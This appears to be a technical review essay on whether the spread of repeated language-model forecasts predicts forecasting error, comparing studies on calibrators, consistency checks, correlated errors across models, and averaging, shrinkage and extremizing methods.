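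In a simulation with known true distributions, training on outcomes alone produced distributions with roughly the right means but badly wrong widths. For events whose true distribution had α = 50 and β = 10, this training gave estimates of 1.4 and 0.4. Adding simulated human forecasts brought the estimates to 44.8 and 9.1. But the simulation drew those forecasts directly from the true distribution, which real crowds can't be expected to match so well.

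On the 1,614 test questions, the calibrator's variance rose with error more consistently than the variance of repeated runs did, and the researchers conclude that it predicts forecasting errors more reliably. But the calibrator receives only the question and one forecast, not the other runs. Its success therefore suggests that a question's topic and the forecast's value help predict error, but it is not evidence about the spread of runs.

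Its curve also has the same problem as the curve for repeated runs. For a Beta distribution with mean m,

variance = m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1)

If α + β were 10 for every question, the variance would be 0.004 for a forecast of 5% and 0.023 for a forecast of 50%. A calibrated forecast of m has an expected Brier score of m(1 − m), which is also higher at 50% than at 5%, so the curve would rise steadily even though the calibrator had learned nothing about which forecasts were less certain. The paper does not include the fair comparison, which would be with a ranking by the corrected forecast's distance from 50%.

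The calibrator improved the forecasts themselves, lowering Claude's score from 0.146 to 0.125. Much of this gain came from correcting overconfidence, which simpler methods also do. Platt scaling, a formula with two numbers fitted to earlier outcomes, lowered Claude's score to 0.129. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market not used in training, the calibrator improved Qwen3 32B's score from 0.238 to 0.228, while Platt scaling made it worse. The researchers don't report whether the calibrator's variance predicted errors on those questions.

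### Disagreement among people

Dai and colleagues also plotted error against human uncertainty, and again the score got worse as uncertainty rose. This gives only partial support for using disagreement among people as a warning sign, because only some of the data measures it. The histograms count individual forecasts for the 420 test questions from Metaculus, but for the 1,194 from Polymarket they count the market's prices at different times between opening and close. A price that climbs steadily from 30% to 95% as news arrives produces a wide histogram even if the traders agree with one another each day.

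Nobody could use that measure in advance, because it includes prices from after the forecast. In early September, the supplier can look up how much a market's price has moved, but not how much it will move before the deadline.

When the researchers trained the calibrator on human forecasts alone, Claude's corrected forecasts scored 0.125, as good as when they trained it on both human forecasts and outcomes. The same late prices may help explain this. The result could come from the means of the human histograms rather than their width, because the average human forecast in the training data had a Brier score of 0.085.

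Economists have studied disagreement in surveys of professional forecasters for much longer. Ramdowar cites a 2010 paper by Lahiri and Sheng, who showed that disagreement misses the uncertainty due to future shocks that affect every forecaster. In a simple version of this argument, each forecaster's error is the sum of a common part, c, and an individual part, e. If the two are independent and average zero,

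expected squared error = variance of c + variance of e

Comparing the forecasters shows only the variance of e. Economists might agree closely on next year's growth and all be wrong because of a war that none of them expected. Disagreement may be a good guide to error in years when common shocks are small, but it can be far too low in turbulent years. Ramdowar also cites Glas, who found in 2020 that the link between disagreement and uncertainty depends on the forecasting setting and on how researchers measure the two.

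On yes-or-no questions, a crowd forecast near 50% indicates uncertainty about the event, but not necessarily disagreement among the crowd's members. In Halawi and colleagues' data, the crowd's Brier score was 0.240 when its forecast was between 30% and 70%, compared with 0.149 overall. This gap doesn't show that disagreement predicts error, because a crowd whose members all say 50% also falls in this range, where a score near 0.25 is expected.

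### Disagreement and market movements

Some evidence for disagreement as a signal comes from finance, where the outcome is how much a price moves. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash play 30 traders reading the transcript of a European Central Bank press conference. Each trader had its own risk tolerance, psychological biases and style of analysis, and predicted interest rates for three maturities. Collodel measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 30 predictions, averaged over ten runs of the simulation.

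Across 293 press conferences between 1998 and 2026, disagreement had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with how much medium-term and long-term rates moved the next day, with a high of 0.53 for two-year rates. Training data about famous episodes such as the 2008 financial crisis might have influenced the model's forecasts, but Collodel reports that the relationship also held for conferences from January 2025 onward. Disagreement also added information beyond the tendency of volatile periods to persist.

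Market movement here meant the difference between the day's highest and lowest rates, which is not a forecast error. The traders' average prediction could be exactly right even on a day when rates swung widely. The traders also had different personalities by design, so their disagreement is not the same as the spread of five identical runs.

Ramdowar found a similar relationship in forecasts of asset prices. The rank correlation between the frameworks' disagreement and an asset's past volatility was between 0.56 and 0.69 on each of the four forecast dates. Language models' forecasts seem to vary more for quantities that fluctuate more. This variation helps show how uncertain the outcome is, but past prices provide much the same information.

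Once Ramdowar divided each error by the asset's volatility, little of the pattern remained. The scaled error was 0.72 for the quarter of cases with the least disagreement and 0.77 for the quarter with the most. Selecting the quarter of cases with the lowest ratio of disagreement to volatility did not help either. Their average error was 18.5 percentage points, worse than the 15.2 for all cases, because very volatile assets can have a low ratio even when the frameworks disagree a lot.

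These results don't rule out a modest benefit from disagreement. The council's error minus the error of predicting no price change was 0.5 points lower in the high-disagreement quarter than in the low-disagreement quarter, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 0.7 points higher.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* also found no significant link between seven models' disagreement about a company's earnings call and the variance of the share's returns around the announcement. This analysis adjusted for company size, the earnings surprise and analysts' earlier disagreement, all of which may help predict market movements. Collodel's correlation of 0.5 was not adjusted, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

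A model can also disagree with a market price. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared models' forecasts with prediction-market prices at different times. The models did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and their disagreement with the market was more informative there than when the price was close to 0 or 100%. Halawi and colleagues likewise found that their system was most competitive when the crowd was unsure. Both findings concern performance relative to the market or crowd, so they don't show whether the model's own error is large. The errors of models and markets were only weakly to moderately correlated (0.19 to 0.41), so the two often did badly on different questions.

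### Contradictions between related forecasts

Forecasts for different questions can also conflict. If a model gives a 60% chance that the union will strike and a 55% chance that it will not, at least one forecast must be wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that contradict themselves more also forecast worse.

They measured a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, whatever happened. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

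−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

in a market where the forecaster's possible losses scale with a stake of one dollar. The profit is zero when p and q add up to 100%. For forecasts of 60% and 55% it is about 2.3 cents. The researchers counted a contradiction as a failure if the profit was at least one cent, which corresponds to forecasts of 50% and 60% for opposite events.

The check most similar to repeated runs compares a model's forecasts for two wordings of the same question. The formula gives a ten-point difference more weight near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% allow a profit of one cent, while 1% and 11% allow nearly six cents. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 56% of the pairs built from Metaculus and Manifold questions. Some of these failures were probably ordinary variation between runs, which would have occurred even with identical wording.

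Another check uses conditional probabilities. The chance of a strike, multiplied by the chance that a strike would last a month if it happened, should equal the chance of a month-long strike.

The table shows the correlation, across forecasters, between average contradiction and average Brier score on 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. A positive number means forecasters with more contradictions tended to be less accurate. The last row gives the correlation between the Brier score and the models' error rate on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge.

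| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same question in different words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted error well on both sets, but rewording predicted it poorly on the news questions. These correlations come from only 12 to 14 forecasters, many of them the same model with different instructions. Even with 12 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.13 would be compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The researchers also acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

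More importantly for the supplier, Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters with each other, not one forecaster's accuracy on different questions. Suppose one model's forecasts typically change by 3 points when the wording changes, another's change by 12, and the second model is less accurate. The supplier would have a reason to choose the first model, but it still wouldn't know whether that model's forecast of a strike is less reliable than its others. The model could be equally accurate whether or not its answers changed with the wording.

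The researchers then tried to improve a forecaster by removing its contradictions. For each question, their method generated related questions, collected GPT-4o mini's forecasts for all of them, and replaced those forecasts with the nearest consistent set. Repeating the procedure made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it targeted, but it did not reliably improve the Brier score or consistency on other checks. Murphy's test of shrinkage, another way of adjusting forecasts after the runs, also found no benefit. Removing a contradiction brings two forecasts closer together, but if both are too high, the result is still too high. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass the rewording and opposite-event checks perfectly.

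## When repeated forecasts agree and are wrong

Suppose that after the strike begins, the parts supplier asks whether the union's members will approve new contracts with all three carmakers by October 31. Ten runs of the model give probabilities of 88, 89, 89, 90, 90, 90, 90, 91, 91 and 92%. Every run finds reports that a deal is close, but none accounts for the members' vote, which starts only after the negotiators sign a deal and takes weeks. The vote is still going on at the deadline, so the question resolves no.

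The pooled forecast of 90% has a Brier score of 0.81. The runs have a spread of 1.1 points and an average score of 0.8101, so their disagreement accounts for almost none of the error. More runs would have made the supplier more confident without improving the forecast.

A score of 0.81 can result from bad luck as well as from an error shared by the runs. If the true chance of approval was 90%, the forecast was correct and the supplier was unlucky, which happens one time in ten. If the true chance was 20%, all ten runs were about 70 points too high. Distinguishing the two explanations requires checking the calibration of many such forecasts.

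### How runs come to share an error

All runs of one model rely on the same training data, so if that data contains little about how the union approves contracts, every run has the same gap in knowledge. Runs can also share a misreading of the resolution rule, because each run receives the same wording and tends to interpret it the same way.

Repeated forecasts can also agree and be wrong because they rely on the same evidence. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polymarket question on which several agents, all copies of one model, read the same documents. They all relied on one misleading document, and their forecast was 68 percentage points from the outcome, for a score of 0.46. When each agent also had some documents that the others lacked, one agent kept a different interpretation and persuaded the others, and the score improved to 0.07. The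 paper gives this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often shared evidence causes such errors.

They also give a formula for how closely two agents' errors correlate. Let ρ be the weight of the shared documents in each agent's forecast. If errors from shared and private documents are independent and equally variable,

correlation = ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

This is 0.16 when ρ is 0.3, 0.5 when ρ is 0.5, 0.84 when ρ is 0.7, and 1 when the agents share everything. In the last case, the agents' forecasts have no spread, however misleading the documents are.

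Accuracy did not follow the formula closely. On 250 Polymarket questions, sharing 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents gave statistically indistinguishable scores, while sharing all of them gave clearly worse ones. Li, Tao and colleagues explain that the agents pass on the documents they cite, so after a round or two they have read much of the same material. The spread is therefore probably more useful as a warning if it is measured before the agents exchange arguments.

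Models also tend to favor yes, perhaps partly because a question about whether something will happen usually comes with news about people trying to make it happen. Schoenegger and colleagues found this bias in twelve models in 2023, and Li, Tao and colleagues found that their agents were overconfident mainly when they gave an event a high probability.

### The same wrong answer three times

*OracleProto* (2026) contains the largest count of repeated mistakes in forecasting. Ma, Ruan and colleagues tested 15 models under various reasoning settings, for a total of 27 configurations, on 300 questions that resolved between March and September 2026. The models could search only for material from before the day of resolution. Each configuration answered every question three times by choosing from a list of options. Some questions had two options, some had more, and 37 allowed several correct options.

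Between 10.3% and 19.7% of the questions received the same wrong answer all three times, depending on the configuration. To judge whether agreement is a sign of accuracy, we also need to know how often three identical answers were right. We calculated the last two columns below from the published rates.

| Configuration | Right all three times | Same wrong answer three times | Share of unanimous answers that were wrong | Accuracy of one answer when the three were not identical |
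|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 49.7% | 12.0% | 19% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 18.0% | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, default | 42.7% | 10.7% | 20% | 41% |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning off | 37.7% | 10.3% | 21% | 39% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, default | 38.3% | 19.7% | 34% | 36% |

When Claude's answers to a question were unanimous, they were wrong 26% of the time, compared with 59% for its answers to the other questions. Part of this gap arises because some questions require picking exactly the right set from a long list, which is harder and also leaves more room for answers to differ.

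Claude gave the same wrong answer all three times on 18% of questions, which is more than independent mistakes can explain. On two-option questions, 30% of its answers were wrong, so three independent answers would all be wrong only about 3% of the time. The same calculation across all three question types gives at most 6% overall, even if wrong answers always matched.

However, some of these repeated wrong answers are bad luck. A forecaster who knows that one option has a 70% chance will choose it every time and be wrong on 30% of such questions. Because the models named options without giving probabilities, the data can't separate bad luck from errors shared across runs.

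Ma and colleagues describe two cases in which the cause is visible. One question asked for the top three drivers at the Monaco Grand Prix. GPT-5.3 Codex at its default setting did not search. It reasoned from the general strength of drivers and teams and gave the same wrong answer three times. At a low reasoning setting, it searched and was right all three times, but its answers agreed because it had read the result in a race report published on the last permitted day.

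The other question asked which book series would be nominated for a Hugo Award, a science fiction prize. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no list of nominees, so it guessed from eligibility rules, popularity and the authors' recent activity. Because it used the same method each time, it chose the same six series in every forecast. Three were right, three were wrong, and it missed one nominee.

Taking a majority vote lowered the scores of all 27 configurations, by 1.1 to 7.8 points out of 100. The vote counted only if at least two complete sets of options were identical, so three different sets that were each partly correct could lose all their credit. The lower scores therefore do not mean that pooling makes probability forecasts worse.

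### Reasoning can make mistakes more alike

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model's mistakes more similar. Althoubi used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Each version answered each of 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and other subjects eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match.

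Reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers matched in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. On a set of hard science questions with four options, the larger model's wrong answers matched 61% of the time without reasoning and 74% with it. Nine comparisons had enough problems on which the versions with and without reasoning each made at least two mistakes. The increase remained in all nine when only those problems were counted, so it was not merely a result of reasoning leaving only the hardest problems unsolved.

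With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct also fell, from 37% to 14% on average. A user of the reasoning version therefore sees fewer mistakes, but is less likely to catch the remaining ones by comparing repeated answers.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" when a model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. According to Althoubi's account of that work, semantic entropy detected mistakes well when the wrong answers varied but did worse than chance on self-consistent errors. This is almost inevitable, because the entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning. Both studies used problems with known answers, so it is still unclear how much reasoning narrows the spread of probability forecasts.

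### Correlated errors in different companies' models

Models from different companies can also make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for one forecast each on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without search. The models' errors (forecast minus outcome) had a mean correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise", and suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture may be responsible.

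A standard formula, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Kish, gives the number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, three models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent models. But this calculation counts the whole difference between forecast and outcome as forecasting error. Part of that difference is chance, which is the same for every model because they all forecast the same outcome.

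If two forecasters both gave every event's true probability, the correlation between their errors would be exactly 1, although neither had made a mistake. Forecasters who know nothing can also have highly correlated errors. Suppose half of all events happen, and two people each toss a coin for every question, writing down 25% for heads and 75% for tails. Their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is 0.80, because the outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors and each person's coin adds only 0.0625.

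The distance between the forecasts is a better test of the "single oracle" reading. Spiro's Brier scores, average errors and correlations are enough to calculate it.

| Pair of models | Error correlation | Typical difference between forecasts (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 25 points |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 29 points |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 29 points |

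These are large differences. The ambiguity decomposition implies that the mean of the three forecasts would have scored about 0.150, against 0.175 for the average model and 0.161 for the best, Claude. The gain of 0.025 over the average model is six times what Alur and colleagues got from averaging ten runs of one system. Some of that gain may come from leakage, because a model with an outcome in its training data will differ sharply from one without it. Spiro judged 27% of the questions likely to have leaked, and the correlation stayed about the same without them.

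The three models still shared a good deal of error. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, far better than the 0.150 that the models would have scored together. The crowd may have had later news, but missing the same news would also give the models shared error. All three also leaned toward yes, GPT-4o by 12 points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Comparing the models with each other would show only the variation between these leans, which has a standard deviation of 3 points, and not the average lean of 11 points.

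Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A fair comparison would require calculating the human correlation from individual forecasts on the same yes-or-no questions, where the shared outcome would raise it too.

### When agreement is justified

Models can also agree because they have found the same good evidence. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven companies' models before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Each model gave probabilities for a win by each team and for a draw. The Brier score here adds the squared errors for all three outcomes, so the worst possible score is 2, and a forecast of one third for each outcome scores 0.67.

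The seven models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Unlike Spiro's figure, this correlation compares the forecasts directly, so the outcomes can't inflate it. Pooling the models improved on the average model by only 0.0047, which implies a spread of about 4 percentage points on each outcome.

The forecasts were good, so this is probably not another case of shared error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecasting with search two hours before kickoff, scored 0.497, and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. Most of the remaining error probably came from chance in the soccer matches. Models with search cited betting odds or markets in their explanations 60 percentage points more often than models without it, so a common source may have made their forecasts similar.

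The soccer forecasts had a wider spread (4 points) than the supplier's (1 point), even though they used the available information almost perfectly and the supplier's involved a serious misreading. To tell a sound forecast from a misreading, the supplier needs an outside reference such as a market price, or a record of how often similar forecasts have come true.

### Whether mixing models repairs the signal

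Combining forecasts from different models can expose some errors that repeated runs of one model share, because the forecasts will then disagree. If ten runs of one model all misread the rule about contract approval and a second model reads it correctly, the supplier will see some forecasts near 90% and others near 20%. This works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake, and that may become less common. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two 2025 studies that found that errors are more strongly correlated among more capable models.

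*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* compared all 101 ways to divide five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Grok 4 was the third most accurate model alone, but leaving it out lowered the combined score the most. On a scale where answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, the best combination scored about 1.7 points lower without Grok. Leaving out either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could stand in for the other.

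The experiment allowed at most three forecasts per model, so it did not directly test taking all five from a single model. It also chose and scored the winning combination on the same 113 questions, which favors lucky combinations, and the results have no confidence intervals. They support adding a dissimilar model to improve accuracy, but they don't show whether the pooled forecast was worse on questions where the models disagreed more.

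In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) chose models by how they reason. They had 25 models solve 350 problems unrelated to forecasting, converted the written reasoning into numerical vectors, and sorted the models into three groups by the similarity of their vectors. They then picked the most typical model from each group.

On 100 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the median forecast of these three models was on the right side of 50% for 81 questions, compared with 80 for all 25 models. On another 100 questions, most of which asked for sets or rankings, the three models scored 0.302 and all 25 scored 0.296. The main benefit of using three models was that it cost about 80% less. Choosing the most dissimilar models within each group did worse, with 78 correct answers and a score of 0.272, even though it used twelve models. A model can be dissimilar to the others because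 it is less accurate.

Chetlapalli and colleagues also assembled 498 committees of models and tested whether committees made better forecasts when their members reasoned more differently. Among committees of similar size, the correlation between diversity of reasoning and forecast quality was 0.21 on the questions about sets and rankings but −0.01 on the yes-or-no questions. They attribute this to the median removing the disagreement before it can affect the answer. Picking a committee for its diversity did not reliably beat picking one at random.

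The analysis compares committees over whole sets of questions, but the supplier wants to know which of one committee's forecasts to distrust. A direct test would draw five runs from one model and one run from each of five models on the same questions, then check which spread better predicts the pooled forecast's error among questions with similar pooled forecasts. The test should first subtract each model's average lean, because a model that always forecasts 10 points lower than the rest would widen the spread on every question without helping to identify the bad forecasts.

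### Training on outcomes

Developers increasingly train models on resolved questions with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions. The model made eight forecasts per question, and training favored those that scored better than the average of the eight.

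Training with the Brier score as the reward can be expected to narrow the spread, because the average penalty across runs includes their variance. Reducing that variance raises the model's reward, even on difficult questions, where a wide spread might have been a warning of error.

The researchers trained five versions, each with a different scoring rule as its reward, and had each version forecast 965 new questions five times. They did not report the spread, but the gain from pooling the forecasts gives a rough estimate of it. The last column shows the square root of that gain, which would equal the typical spread if they had pooled with the mean instead of the median.

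| Reward used in training | Average run's Brier score | Median of five runs | Gain from pooling | Approximate spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | 0.0073 | 8.5 points |
| Logarithmic score | 0.1653 | 0.1627 | 0.0026 | 5.1 points |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 0.0038 | 6.2 points |
| Spherical score | 0.1680 | 0.1648 | 0.0032 | 5.7 points |
| Beta score, stressing low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.1645 | 0.0032 | 5.7 points |
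| Beta score, stressing the area near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.1701 | 0.0030 | 5.5 points |

Accuracy rose as the spread narrowed, and most of the improvement remained after pooling. The median forecasts improved by 0.009 to 0.018, so training reduced the error the forecasts shared as well as their spread.

Agreement between runs increased more than accuracy did. The gain from pooling, which approximates the variance between runs, fell by about half to two thirds, while the average run's Brier score fell by only 7% to 11%. Excess error may have fallen by a larger percentage, because the Brier score also includes irreducible error. Even so, a drop in spread of a third would be a poor guide to how much the forecasts had improved.

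The version trained with the last reward in the table had about a third less spread than the original model, but a separate statistical analysis estimated that its forecasts contained more noise, meaning variation unrelated to the outcomes. This is probably because the model reacted to irrelevant details in the questions the same way on every run, which would be shared error.

Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect outside forecasting. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that a model's choice of first word became steadily more predictable during training and that its outputs became more alike. This happened mostly with examples that already earned high rewards. If forecasting models behave the same way, their repeated forecasts would converge mainly on questions where they are already accurate, and a wider spread could still indicate a less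 accurate forecast. Turtel and colleagues could have tested this with their five forecasts per question, but they did not publish such a test.

A rule such as "distrust any forecast with a spread above 8 points" would stop working if the supplier changed models. A spread of 8 points was ordinary for the original gpt-oss-120b but would be wide for any of the trained versions. The supplier would have to reset the threshold for each new version, using questions that the version forecast before they resolved.

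## What to do with a forecast whose runs disagree

The parts supplier's five runs put the chance of a strike at 35, 50, 55, 70 and 90%. The supplier can average them, adjust the average with a formula, search for more evidence, train a program to combine forecasts, or ask a person. These options are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and they rest on different assumptions about why the runs disagree.

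### Averaging

Averaging the existing runs removes most of the extra error from relying on one run, and it requires no new runs. The supplier can average the probabilities, which gives 60%. It can also convert each forecast to log-odds, average those and convert back, which gives 63% because the 90% run then has more influence.

The choice of average makes little difference. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), another version of the paper on the agent with a running summary, compared averages on ForecastBench questions. The log-odds mean of five runs beat the ordinary mean by 0.2 points on the Brier Index, which could easily be chance, and beat the median by 0.4 points. Alur and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest of ten runs before averaging and got 0.1142, almost the same as the plain mean's 0.1140.

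### Shrinking toward a prior

If scattered runs are less trustworthy, the supplier could move their average toward a prior such as 50%. Murphy gives a model for deciding how far. Let yₖ be the log-odds of run k, and let θ be the log-odds the system would give if its forecasts had no random scatter. The model assumes that

- each yₖ follows a bell curve around θ with variance σ², and
- θ follows a bell curve around 0 (a probability of 50%) with variance τ².

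The mean of K runs, ȳ, then has a variance of σ²/K around θ. The best estimate of θ weights ȳ and the prior by the inverse of their variances, K/σ² and 1/τ². Because the prior is centered on 0, the estimate is αȳ, where

α = Kτ² / (Kτ² + σ²)

The forecast is αȳ converted back to a probability. If the runs agree, σ² is small, α is close to 1 and the average hardly changes. If the runs disagree widely, α falls and the forecast moves toward 50%.

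The formula requires a value for τ, which is hard to choose. Murphy therefore also uses a simpler rule,

α = max(f, 1 − c·s)

where s is the standard deviation of the runs' log-odds, c is 0.7, and f is a floor of 0.3 that stops the forecast from collapsing to 50%.

The supplier's runs have log-odds of −0.62, 0, 0.20, 0.85 and 2.20, with a mean of 0.525 and a variance of 1.147. With τ = 1, the model gives α = 5/(5 + 1.147) = 0.81 and a forecast of 61%. In the simpler rule, s is 1.07, so α would be 1 − 0.7 × 1.07 = 0.25, but the floor raises it to 0.3, and the forecast is 54%.

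The results differ so much because the model and the simpler rule correct different errors. The model corrects only for random scatter, which more runs would also remove. With 100 runs and the same variance, its α would be 0.99. The simpler rule doesn't depend on the number of runs, so its α would still be 0.3. Shrinking the forecast that much after 100 runs makes sense only if a wide spread suggests that the long-run average is itself too extreme.

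Murphy tuned the simpler rule on 113 Metaculus questions. It raised the logarithmic score from 34.8 to 36.0, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, and improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.143. These gains are probably overstated, because Murphy tuned and scored the rule on the same questions. They are also small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the score of 36.0 runs from 22 to 49. Platt scaling, which ignores spread, raised the logarithmic score to 39.5, even though Murphy scored each question using a fit that excluded it.

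On ForecastBench, the simpler rule lowered the logarithmic score from 54.2 to 50.4. One likely reason is that it measures spread in log-odds, which magnifies small differences between low probabilities. Runs of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 2% have a log-odds mean equivalent to 3%, and the rule moves the forecast to 23%. Only about 12% of the events in Murphy's market questions happened, so adjustments like this would often worsen the score. Shrinking toward a base rate of 12% with the same α would give about 7.5%.

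In another test, Murphy used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose α. This method fits α on all the questions but one, applies it to the remaining question, and repeats this for every question. On the Metaculus set, the method gave some shrinkage, which improved the results. On ForecastBench, it gave α = 1, meaning no shrinkage.

The ForecastBench result is evidence that the forecasts as a whole were not too extreme. It is weak evidence about spread, because Murphy's formula for this test applies one α to the whole question set. Suppose the best α is 1.2 for questions with a narrow spread and 0.8 for those with a wide spread. Spread would then be useful, but the best single α could still be about 1. Murphy also restricted α to between 0 and 1, so the procedure could not have made forecasts more extreme.

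The regression described earlier for testing spread estimates α as b + c × s, where s is the spread. Fitting b and c on resolved questions would show whether forecasts need correcting in general and whether those with a wide spread need a different correction. Murphy's simpler rule corresponds to b = 1 and c = −0.7, with s in log-odds.

A market price is often a better prior than 50%. Alur and colleagues estimated the best weighted average of their system's forecast and the price. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the price received about two thirds of the weight. The combination scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price and 0.126 for the system. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system was better than the price, and combining the two worsened the system's score from 0.075 to 0.079.

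If a market put the chance of a strike at 75%, the weights from the busy markets would turn the supplier's 60% into about 70%. Alur and colleagues used the same weights for every question in a set, but the supplier could estimate separate weights for wide and narrow spreads. If the model's weight were lower when its runs scatter, that would be direct evidence that spread is useful.

Putting the prior in the prompt has less predictable effects. In Murphy's tests, showing the agent the market price raised its Brier Index on market questions by 7.1 points. But giving a model without search the base rate for each type of database question lowered its index from 59.8 to 51.9, which is below the 58.3 that the unchanged base rates would have scored.

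### The case for a more extreme forecast

Disagreement can also be a reason to move the forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. Suppose two analysts start out thinking a strike is 50% likely. One reads a report that raises the odds to 4 to 1 and forecasts 80%. The other reads an independent report that raises them to 1.5 to 1 and forecasts 60%. Someone who had read both reports would multiply the odds to get 6 to 1, or 86%. The average of the two forecasts, 70%, is too cautious because each analyst lacks the other's evidence.

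*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to a 2014 paper by Baron and colleagues, which also gives another reason to extremize. Probabilities cannot go above 100%, so a noisy forecast of a likely event can be much too low but only slightly too high. For example, 72% and 99.3% are equally far from 95% in log-odds, but their average is 86%. The wider the scatter, the further the average falls below 95%. Averaging in log-odds corrects this error but not the one caused by divided evidence.

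Satopää and colleagues, also in 2014, proposed a formula with one parameter that controls how far to extremize. It can take the same form as Murphy's, with an α above 1 instead of below it. For forecasters who start at 50% and have entirely separate evidence, the right α equals the number of forecasters, because their log-odds should be summed. If they all have the same evidence, α should be 1. A 2016 paper by Satopää and colleagues covers the cases in between and links the right amount of extremizing to how much the forecasters' information differs.

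Alur and colleagues set α to √3 (about 1.73), a value proposed in earlier theoretical work. The table shows the results of applying different values of α to the supplier's runs.

| Method | α | Forecast | Brier score if the union strikes | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's simpler rule | 0.30 | 54% | 0.212 | 0.291 |
| Murphy's model with τ = 1 | 0.81 | 61% | 0.156 | 0.366 |
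| Log-odds mean | 1 | 63% | 0.138 | 0.395 |
| Extremizing by √3 | 1.73 | 71% | 0.082 | 0.508 |
| Entirely separate evidence | 5 | 93% | 0.005 | 0.870 |

The 71% forecast has a better expected score than the 54% forecast if the true chance of a strike is above about 63%. The 93% forecast would be overconfident, because five runs of one model mostly retrieve the same news.

Extremizing a forecast by pushing it away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction if the event is rare. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and two forecasters with separate evidence both say 20%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.25, so their combined forecast should be 36%. Multiplying their log-odds by √3 would instead lower the forecast to 8%. Extremizing should therefore move a forecast away from the base rate, the same point that shrinkage should move it toward.

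Extremizing lowered Alur and colleagues' Brier score from 0.1140 for the plain mean to 0.1085 with log-odds averaging, and to 0.1076 when they applied the same factor to the plain mean. They attribute the gain to hedging by language models. In one case, a model first estimated a better than 99% chance that a swimming record would last the week, then lowered this to 98% because of upcoming meets and to 97% to allow for unlikely events.

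Hedging by models may not be the whole explanation. The superforecasters' median forecasts were also most accurate when extremized by a factor of about 1.72, which fits the argument about people with different evidence. Alur and colleagues applied the factor to every question, whether or not the runs agreed, so their result supports extremizing this system's forecasts in general but doesn't show that forecasts with a wide spread should be extremized more.

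Other systems need the opposite correction. The seven models that Dai and colleagues tested without search were overconfident, so extremizing would probably have made their forecasts worse. A correction fitted to one set of questions may also work poorly on another. When Alur and colleagues fitted their factor to an older set, it scored 0.1104, worse than the fixed √3.

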